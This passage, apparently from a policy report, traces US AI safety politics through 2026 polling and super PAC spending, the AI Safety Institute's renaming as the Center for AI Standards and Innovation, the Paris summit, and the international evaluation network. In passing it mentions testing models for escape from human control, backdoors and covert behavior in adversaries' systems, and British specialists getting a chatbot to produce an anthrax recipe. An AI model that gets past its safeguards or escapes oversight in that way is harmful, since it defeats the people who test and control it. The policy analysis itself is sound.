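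Two other polls asked voters about the main Republican arguments, though without a full party breakdown. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64 percent of 1,074 likely voters surveyed in September 2026 thought government needs to regulate AI, while 26 percent thought it should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News survey favored careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prefer speed, but most Republicans still favored careful development.

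A gap between the parties has nevertheless begun to open. In Navigator's two surveys on regulation, the difference between Democrats and Republicans grew from four points in December 2025 to 13 in October 2026, as Democrats went up 11 points and Republicans two. Two surveys by one pollster are weak evidence for a trend, but the direction makes sense if Democrats were reacting to a Republican president who had taken the other side.

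Republican voters also seem not to have connected the issue with Trump. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of them approved of his work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy and 42 percent were unsure about it. Although 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, 28 percent thought Trump did, and 42 percent thought he put innovation first.

The public had also not decided which party to trust on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on the issue in mid-September 2026 (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42 percent to 29. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats, 21 percent trusted the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither. Much of the disagreement between the polls probably comes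 from the answer choices they offered. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only if people volunteered it, which pushes undecided people toward a party.

The partisan split over AI safety was among officials and donors, who could divide over it because few voters cared much about AI. In December 2025, only 7 percent of Navigator's respondents put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress. By October 2026 the share was 21 percent, still far behind the cost of living at 61 percent. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. At least until 2026, a politician could adopt the donors' position on AI without losing votes over it.

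None of these surveys asked about the US center, which most respondents have surely never heard of. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) comes closest, finding that large majorities of both parties, in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, favored a federal agency devoted to monitoring and regulating AI. Navigator's respondents were less enthusiastic about government. When they could pick up to three bodies to trust with regulating AI, 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry, and 33 percent chose a new federal agency.

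Democrats and Republicans differed most clearly on foreign cooperation. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. This could be a problem for the international network of institutes, which has much weaker support among Republicans than domestic testing does.

### Trump and the Republican dissenters

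Republican politicians had never been as united as the platform suggested. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal, championed by Cruz, to stop states from regulating AI. Trump tried to get much the same result by executive order that December. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* pointed out that the order defied voters in both red and blue states, including California and South Dakota.

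The argument among Republicans intensified in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He also wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two weeks after the "hoax" comment, he announced a voluntary accord in which leading developers agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits, with no stated penalty for companies that break it.

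In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that his government opposed any robust regulation. He had moved from denying the danger to accepting that somebody should manage it, but he still wanted companies to do that voluntarily.

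Others on the right wanted more. Nicastro's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (2026) called the need for a political response increasingly urgent. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, demanded federal action, as did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, challenged the China argument, saying that the United States could slow down if Washington made a serious effort to secure matching Chinese restraint. Two days after the midterms, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's accord into law.

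The older position still had powerful supporters. In *Trump sees the China threat* (July 2026), Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for NIST, wrote that the race with China depended on smart policy and "not government control".

### Campaign money and the midterms

By 2026 donors had organized around the label. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, ran a tracker that sorted campaign funds into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) used its figures to count $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, campaign funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Pro-safety groups spent $44.4 million of that and pro-innovation groups spent $27.9 million.

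Leading the Future was the main pro-innovation fund. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Its backers argued that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. Public First wanted binding rules for frontier developers. Its chief donor, Anthropic, gave $20 million early in the year, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, and $40 million in all by November.

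Anthropic's political spending made the accusation of regulatory capture harder to dismiss, because a frontier developer was now paying for campaigns to regulate frontier developers. But OpenAI's president was paying for campaigns against regulation, so the industry had no shared interest in safety rules for anyone to serve.

Public First tried to keep the cause bipartisan by running separate funds for each party's candidates, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Neither name contains "AI" or "safety". The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in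 South Carolina*).

The scale of the Democratic victory makes the effect of this spending hard to judge. Two other pro-safety funds, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to defeat ten candidates between them. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a very bad year for the party. Gage herself cautioned that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

How much AI affected votes is also disputed. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's conclusion fits better with the low priority that voters gave AI in October, and the exit poll did not separate AI from data centers. Voters decided directly on data centers in 41 local measures and went against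 the industry in 40 of them.

Democratic candidates had talked mostly about household bills, jobs and corruption. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a campaign group critical of the big technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertising about tech accountability. It found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The advertisements in the 136 races most often linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to pay-to-play politics in Washington. Some warned about AI's dangers, but the campaign was hardly about testing frontier models.

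Politicians in both parties now avoid the term "AI safety", or at least use another first. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed "guardrails", a word Trump had used a few weeks earlier and Quinnipiac used in a poll of voters. In the same series of essays, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, wrote about winning the AI race "safely".

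The law firm WilmerHale, in its client briefing *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats, with a few races outstanding. It expected the new majorities to ask how the US center's mission had changed through two renamings, what model evaluations it was now doing, and whether changes in its leadership and staff had damaged its capacity and independence.

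Hashim thought the result made a strong law on frontier AI much more likely in early 2027, including mandatory testing of the most powerful models. Such a bill would still need a few Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and it would have fewer Republican supporters in Congress than Public First had hoped to elect. If it passes mainly on Democratic votes, any institute it strengthens will again be identified with one party.

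## The US institute from Biden to Trump, November 2023 to June 2025

The US Commerce Department tied its AI safety institute to President Biden from the first announcement. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) had the heading "At the Direction of President Biden" and presented the institute as support for the duties that Biden's executive order had given the department that week. NIST would run the institute, which would help write standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to study new risks and known harms, and work with similar bodies in allied countries, including Britain's.

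In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped design Biden's executive order, as the institute's first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. In the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly said that the institute's first priority would be the tasks in Biden's order, and that it should become "a long-term asset for the country and the world". Prioritizing those tasks put the long-term goal at risk, because the next president could cancel them.

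Raimondo later added to the team, with Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on training models to follow human preferences, as head of AI safety (Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). By January 2025 the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, including recruits from Stanford and MIT (Bloomberg Law, *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO*, 2025).

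The institute had thirty staff and no legal powers, so it could test only what companies chose to show it. On 29 August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and do joint research with it on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST again described this work as building on Biden's order.

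### Support from both parties

Some of what the institute did in 2024 made it easier for Republicans to defend, whether or not officials intended this. Its agreements were voluntary, and the strategy it published in May was based on the claim that safety helps innovation. Most importantly, its work moved toward national security.

On 24 October 2024, 12 days before the election, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It made the institute the government's main contact with private AI developers and directed it to set up voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, according to the law firm Covington (2024). The tests were to cover a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, to do harm on its own, and to automate the building of other dangerous models. In a fact sheet reproduced by the American Presidency Project,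 the White House promised the institute closer links with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the Energy Department.

Two weeks after Trump won, the institute set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security. The Commerce Department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its members as experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. If the new administration wanted to close the institute, it would now have to explain the decision to the security agencies.

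The institute had also signed a testing agreement with xAI, the AI company of Elon Musk, who spent much of 2024 campaigning for Trump. Neither side announced it. The public learned of it in March 2025, when Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, mentioned it on a podcast.

By December 2024 the institute had supporters in both parties. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services to the whole government (Bloomberg Government, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, 2024). Industry groups representing Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking Congress to make the institute permanent, but bills to do so failed that year. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, had argued in November that a Republican administration could do focused work on major AI risks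 more easily than a Democratic one, because Republicans would not suspect it of a progressive agenda.

The weakness in this preparation was that most of it consisted of documents from the Biden administration. Even the security memorandum was written because the executive order required it, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out.

### What the revocation did

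On his first day back in office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the one on AI. Many people expected the institute to disappear with the AI order, but it survived, for reasons that matter to any institute without a statute.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the departments. It cannot give them powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has provided, and revoking it does not change their legal powers. Biden's order told NIST to write guidelines on generative AI, secure software and synthetic content, and to make testing environments available, but it did not create an institute. The Commerce Department did that separately, under authority it already had, as Robusto explained in *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, written for the advocacy group Americans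 for Responsible Innovation. Trump's order also contained the standard clause preserving departments' legal authority.

NIST's own legal duties on AI also survived. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* traces them to two laws. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress enacted in the last weeks of Trump's first term, directs NIST to support standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI and to develop a framework for managing its risks. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 adds testbeds for robust and trustworthy systems. Both laws predate the institute and don't mention it, but they gave NIST a reason to keep employing people who could do the institute's work.

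So the institute rested on a decision by one commerce secretary, and another could reverse it. The revocation removed the institute's main assignment and put it under review, but did not abolish it. Trump ordered White House officials to examine everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind. On 23 January a second order called for a review of work done under Biden's AI order, and for the suspension or removal of anything that hindered American dominance in AI. Robusto wrote that career staff in this position normally start no new work and wait for the new administration to approve what remains.

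The compulsory part of Biden's policy did worse than the voluntary part. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report on their most powerful models, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump's general freeze on regulation stopped it. The institute's voluntary agreements with companies were already in force and did not depend on a rule.

### The threat to the staff

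Kelly left on 5 February 2025. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) quoted Kelly's parting message that the institute's "future is bright". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither the institute nor its parent had a permanent head. The administration left the institute's staff out of the February AI summit in Paris.

The largest threat to the institute in this period came next and had little to do with AI. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, was dismissing probationary employees across the government. Probationary employees are mostly in their first year or two in a job and have few protections against being fired. Nearly everyone at the institute had joined within the past year or so.

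On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, which would gut the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar number and added that some employees had received only verbal notices and that officials had not settled the final scope. The next day, Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". The 497 people were about one in seven of NIST's 3,400 employees, and the institute's entire staff would have made up only about 6 percent of the 497.

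The plan also seemed at odds with the views of Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate had confirmed as commerce secretary the day before the plan was reported. At a hearing three weeks earlier, he had praised NIST's AI scientists and said the government should set AI standards with a light touch, as it had in cybersecurity.

On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees rather than 497. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices running the CHIPS Act's semiconductor program and none of the 73 were technical staff. That spared the institute, because all its employees counted as technical.

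Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed the institute's escape from cuts to objections from Congress, support from the technology industry, and the staff's technical expertise. The evidence is strongest for the last of these, because an exemption for technical staff across NIST would have saved the institute even without outside support. Congressional pressure may have helped to produce that exemption, since the Republican senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran had all objected to gutting the institute, but nobody has shown that it did. Some former officials and industry watchers also thought the xAI agreement was a good sign. Musk had an obvious conflict of interest but had supported California's failed bill to regulate AI, so his influence could have helped or hurt the institute.

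NIST's semiconductor offices lost more people than the rest of the agency combined, even though Congress had created their program by law and given it tens of billions of dollars. A statute prevents a president from ending a program by executive order, but it does much less to protect employees who are still on probation.

### Three months of waiting

In late February, Axios (2025) reported that the institute was still testing frontier models for national security risks and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. Anthropic said that both the American and British institutes had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release that month.

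The institute's political position was less settled. Young delayed a new bill to authorize it until the administration's plans were clear, and was willing to change the institute's name. A spokesman for Senator Ted Cruz told Axios that Cruz's committee saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" In March NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with research partners. By then, anyone hoping to save the institute could see that dropping the word "safety" was the easiest concession to make.

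The administration nearly kept the word "safety" in the institute's name. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the change would come within days, and that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Secretary Lutnick still said that people wanted somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added that the government would not regulate AI, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A week later, the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is not public who removed "safety" from the name, or why.

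### The old mandate and the new one

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards" and, in the next sentence, that the center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

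The list of tasks below that quotation is much more precise. The table compares that list with the institute's tasks under Biden, taken from the 2023 announcement, the 2024 agreements, the October memorandum and the November taskforce.

| Task | Under Biden | From June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Main government contact for AI developers | Main government contact for industry | Kept |
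| Agreements with companies | Voluntary, with access to models before and after release | Voluntary, with no mention of access before release | Kept, but vaguer |
| Weapons and cyber tests | Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Unclassified tests for the same risks | Kept |
| Models acting on their own | Tests for autonomous harm and for automated AI development | Not listed | Dropped |
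| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Security, through voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed | Dropped |
| Known harms to the public | Testing environments for researchers | Not listed | Dropped |
| Work with other agencies | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, NSA, NIH | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office, intelligence agencies | Kept, without the health agency |
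| Rivals' AI | Not listed | Assess adversaries' systems, their adoption, and any backdoors or foreign influence in them | Added |
| Foreign governments | Align work with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and seek US dominance of AI standards | Replaced |

The loss of tests for models acting on their own was probably the least noticed change. Lutnick's list confines the center to "demonstrable risks", and in 2025 it was much easier to demonstrate that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen than that one could escape human control. The list includes covert malicious behavior, but only in adversaries' systems.

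Work on social harms mattered less to the institute than the dispute over it suggests. Much of the government's work on bias took place elsewhere in NIST. Lutnick could not end that work with a press release, because the National AI Initiative Act still directs NIST to support guidelines for testing AI systems for bias. The law gives that duty to NIST as a whole, so the center itself does not have to carry it out.

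The foreign tasks went furthest beyond the original mandate, because a testing body now had to argue against other countries' rules, including some that those countries' own institutes were helping to write. The center was also to cooperate regularly with the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls.

### Continuity or a change of purpose

MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new center a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited support from both parties, industry and the public. His group had campaigned to save the institute and helped organize a coalition of more than 45 organizations behind it, so it had reason to call the outcome a success and to hold the administration to continuing that mission.

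The table supports Carson on testing. The host agency stayed the same, and Lutnick's wording on contact with industry closely follows that of Biden's memorandum. The House Science Committee (2026), under a Republican chair, also treated the center as the same body, describing it as one that the Biden administration had established and Lutnick had restructured.

The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School wrote that the administration had kept its commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory (Carvao, 2025). By July Carvao was more critical and described a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the rebranding a "major change".

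Carvao's second account gives the old institute too much credit for accountability, since it had no power over companies and presented itself as supporting innovation. But Carvao is right that the center's purpose changed in one important respect. Lutnick wanted it to "evaluate and enhance" American AI and told it to defend American technology abroad. An official who found a serious flaw in an American model would now work for a body with a formal duty to promote such models.

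Carson's reading better describes the center's daily work in the summer of 2025, while Carvao's better describes what political leaders could ask of it later. Staff could keep running the same cyber and biological tests under the new mandate, but it gave them less protection if they wanted to test for loss of control or publish something that a leading American company disliked.

### The six measures in June 2025

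The institute survived as a unit of NIST, though NIST's website describes it as "re-established" under the new name, which could mean either that it continued or that it was replaced.

**Name.** Both "safety" and "institute" were gone.

The center kept its core testing work, lost its tasks on autonomous models and public harms, and gained duties in competing with China and opposing foreign regulation.

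No law set aside money for the center, so its funding depended on NIST's managers and on Congress's yearly spending bills. The administration had proposed cuts to NIST, though MacKenzie noted that its outline budget would maintain funding for AI research.

The technical staff kept their jobs in the March dismissals, but by June Kelly had been gone for four months. NIST's presentation to its advisory committee on 10 June listed seven acting officials, including NIST's director, Craig Burkhardt, but no head of the center (NIST, 2025).

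**Freedom to publish** was the least certain of the six. In his list, Lutnick asked for guidelines, best practices and evaluations but did not say whether the evaluation results would be made public. The institute had published its findings on American models in late 2024, under Biden, and the test for the center would be whether it did so again under Trump.

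## The Paris summit of February 2025 and the change of vocabulary

Four months before Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the US center's name, the word was already losing favor abroad. Delegates from more than 100 countries met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told them he had not come to talk about AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. Within days the British government had dropped the word from its own institute's name. Most of the shift away from AI safety, however, was under way before the summit.

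### The wording of four summits

Britain hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the Paris summit in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Each ended with a non-binding declaration. The UK government published the first two, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada posted the Paris statement, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade, posted the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The table shows how often four words appear in the body of each text.

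| Summit | First signatories | "safety" | "risk" | "security" | "innovation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 12 | 18 | 0, apart from "food security" and "cybersecurity" | 2 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders' text) | 10 countries and the EU | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
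| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The Seoul text is about half as long as Bletchley's, so "safety" appears in it at least as often relative to length. The word became less common in the Paris text, where two of its four uses refer to the earlier summits. By New Delhi even the adjective "safe" was gone, and the relevant heading was "Secure and Trusted AI".

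Neither "innovation" nor "security" replaced "safety" in these texts, since "innovation" became only slightly more common and "security" did not appear as a topic until 2026. The Paris signatories wrote mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainability. India emphasized AI's effect on development and its practical applications at New Delhi, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). "Security" replaced "safety" within national governments instead, chiefly in London.

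The guest list explains part of the change in vocabulary. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that Britain capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from about 30 countries with relatively advanced AI, while France invited more than 1,000 people. Most of the countries that joined later have no company building frontier models, so a text about affordable computing power is much more useful to them than one about testing such models.

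### Vance's speech

Vance made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers rather than replace them.

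Vance's best-known line was that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also repeated the charge of regulatory capture, telling the audience to ask who benefits when a dominant company requests safety rules. Near the end, in a passage that gets much less attention, he conceded that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

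The speech did not mention the US institute or the testing of models, but Lutnick turned two of its themes into duties that made up a good part of the new mandate he gave the center that June. Vance objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, naming the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, and promised to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities.

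Nobody from the institute was in the official delegation. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), citing three unnamed sources, reported that the administration had canceled the trips of Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including the institute's representatives. Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office went instead. The cancellation shows that the White House was keeping AI diplomacy to itself. It is weaker evidence of a decision about the institute, because it covered two whole departments, the institute's director had left that same week, and the institute was still testing models at the end of the month.

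### Who signed, and why two governments refused

France, India and China signed the Paris statement, as did every member of the ten-member international network of AI safety institutes except Britain and the United States. Six of the 29 Bletchley participants were missing from the first list of signatories: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes several Bletchley countries besides Britain and the United States as having refused. Some of these may only have been slow to sign, since Climate Action later counted 61 countries, three more than at first.

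The American government never gave a reason for not signing the declaration. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported that it offered no explanation on the day, and the Law Gazette reported that it had declined to set one out. CSIS attributes the refusal to the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, and RUSI calls a similar explanation widespread speculation. It is still plausible, because Trump had begun withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement three weeks earlier and one of the statement's headline priorities was making AI sustainable for "people and the planet".

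A British government spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that ministers agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The second complaint is fair, since the word "security" does not appear in the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, nevertheless found it hard to see what the government objected to. Downing Street denied following Washington. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

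Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration a year later is hard to reconcile with its official explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. Britain had objected that the Paris text was too vague about security, yet the New Delhi text did not mention safety, risk or national security, and included a preference for "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States, which had also refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi text too. That fits the suspicion, denied by Downing Street, that Britain had followed the American position in Paris, though a great deal else had changed in a year.

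### How much Paris changed

On the day of the speech, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credited Vance with having "reset the global dialogue" on AI policy. R Street, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech, but many disappointed safety advocates gave much the same account of it.

France had settled on a different kind of summit while Biden was still president. In May 2024, leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France and India then ran a working group on AI governance for seven months, with 29 states and a number of companies and civil society groups (Singh and Verdier, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Its remit was deliberately broad, and safety frameworks were one item among many. A week before the summit, Emmanuel Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, promised a tone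 that was "neither catastrophising, nor naive" (Fortune, 2025). France also wanted to show off its roughly 750 AI companies, and it secured investment pledges of more than €109 billion.

The closing statement was finished before Vance spoke, so his appearance at the summit did not affect its wording. All EU governments had approved it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), and the version the Council circulated the next day had only a minor change to the title.

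European leaders had their own reasons to talk less about risk. In September 2024 Mario Draghi warned, in a report on European competitiveness requested by the Commission, that the EU was falling behind in technology, partly because of its rules. In Paris the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke directly after Vance and said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". She also announced a plan to bring investment to €200 billion, which must have been prepared before Vance's speech.

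Britain had changed course in January, when Starmer's government published a plan to use AI for economic growth. Its measures included AI Growth Zones. Trump had replaced Biden's AI order the same month, so Vance was describing an existing policy.

The Paris summit gets credit for the change of vocabulary because several changes came soon after it. Britain renamed its institute that week, and CSIS reported widespread rumors at the summit that the American one would be next. In March, NIST removed "AI safety" from its research agreement. The election explains the American steps more easily than the summit does. Vance's speech probably didn't prompt Britain's renaming, because officials would have had only a few days to draw up a new identity for a 15-month-old institute.

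The Paris summit brought these separate decisions together in public, and officials elsewhere could see that safety no longer had a sponsor among the largest powers. France and the United States had converged on tone but not on policy, as Macron still told the summit that AI needed rules in order to move forward. According to CSIS, many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so, but none presented its framework in Paris, and they used the stage for new products instead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

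Technical work continued in the background. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 contributors had published the first *International AI Safety Report* a week earlier. The institutes also had their own forum, which depended much less on heads of government.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with an annex to the Seoul declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), in which leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election, with the American institute as its first chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United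 States.

The network of AI safety institutes continued after the Paris summit. Its directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, on the sidelines of a machine learning conference, and the network still had "Safety" in its title. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed the United States among those present, a month after Lutnick had renamed the US center.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the change reflected the pace of AI development, and that Britain would become the network's coordinator. It does not mention that the old name no longer matched the network's members. Britain and the United States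 had dropped "Safety" from their institutes' names, and the French and EU bodies had never used it.

The new name also made the network easier for the Trump administration to support. The US center hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presented American participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network, although the US center did not take that name until seven months after the launch. The Trump administration had repudiated Biden's AI policy but was now claiming one of his administration's projects as its own. No official has said that the members changed the network's name to keep the United States in, but the change probably helped.

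The network's work has also become narrower. In February 2026 it produced eight points of agreement, which the British institute summarized in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are basic good practice: set a clear objective, make results reproducible, report uncertainty, and test in more than one language. One of the five open questions was whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning accounts of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm. The network had not settled this, although governments had agreed at Bletchley two years earlier to identify AI safety risks of shared concern.

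In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guide, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests that outside evaluators run using existing benchmarks. The guide recommends scoring every model in the same way, but it allows evaluators to vary the prompts to find the most a model can do, since a badly chosen prompt may not show it. It also recommends checking automated graders against human judgment on a sample of answers.

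The guide leaves out much of what AI safety institutes were set up to do, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. It covers little of the kind of work done by the British specialists who got a chatbot to produce an anthrax recipe. NAAIMES defends the focus on automated tests by saying that new evaluators are likely to run them first, and the British institute says that members will next concentrate on agents. Starting with the easiest methods is reasonable, though they are also the least likely to offend any member government.

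Individual members have gone further under their own names. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on three of the five open questions. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods as fully as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as data on weapons or ways around a model's safeguards.

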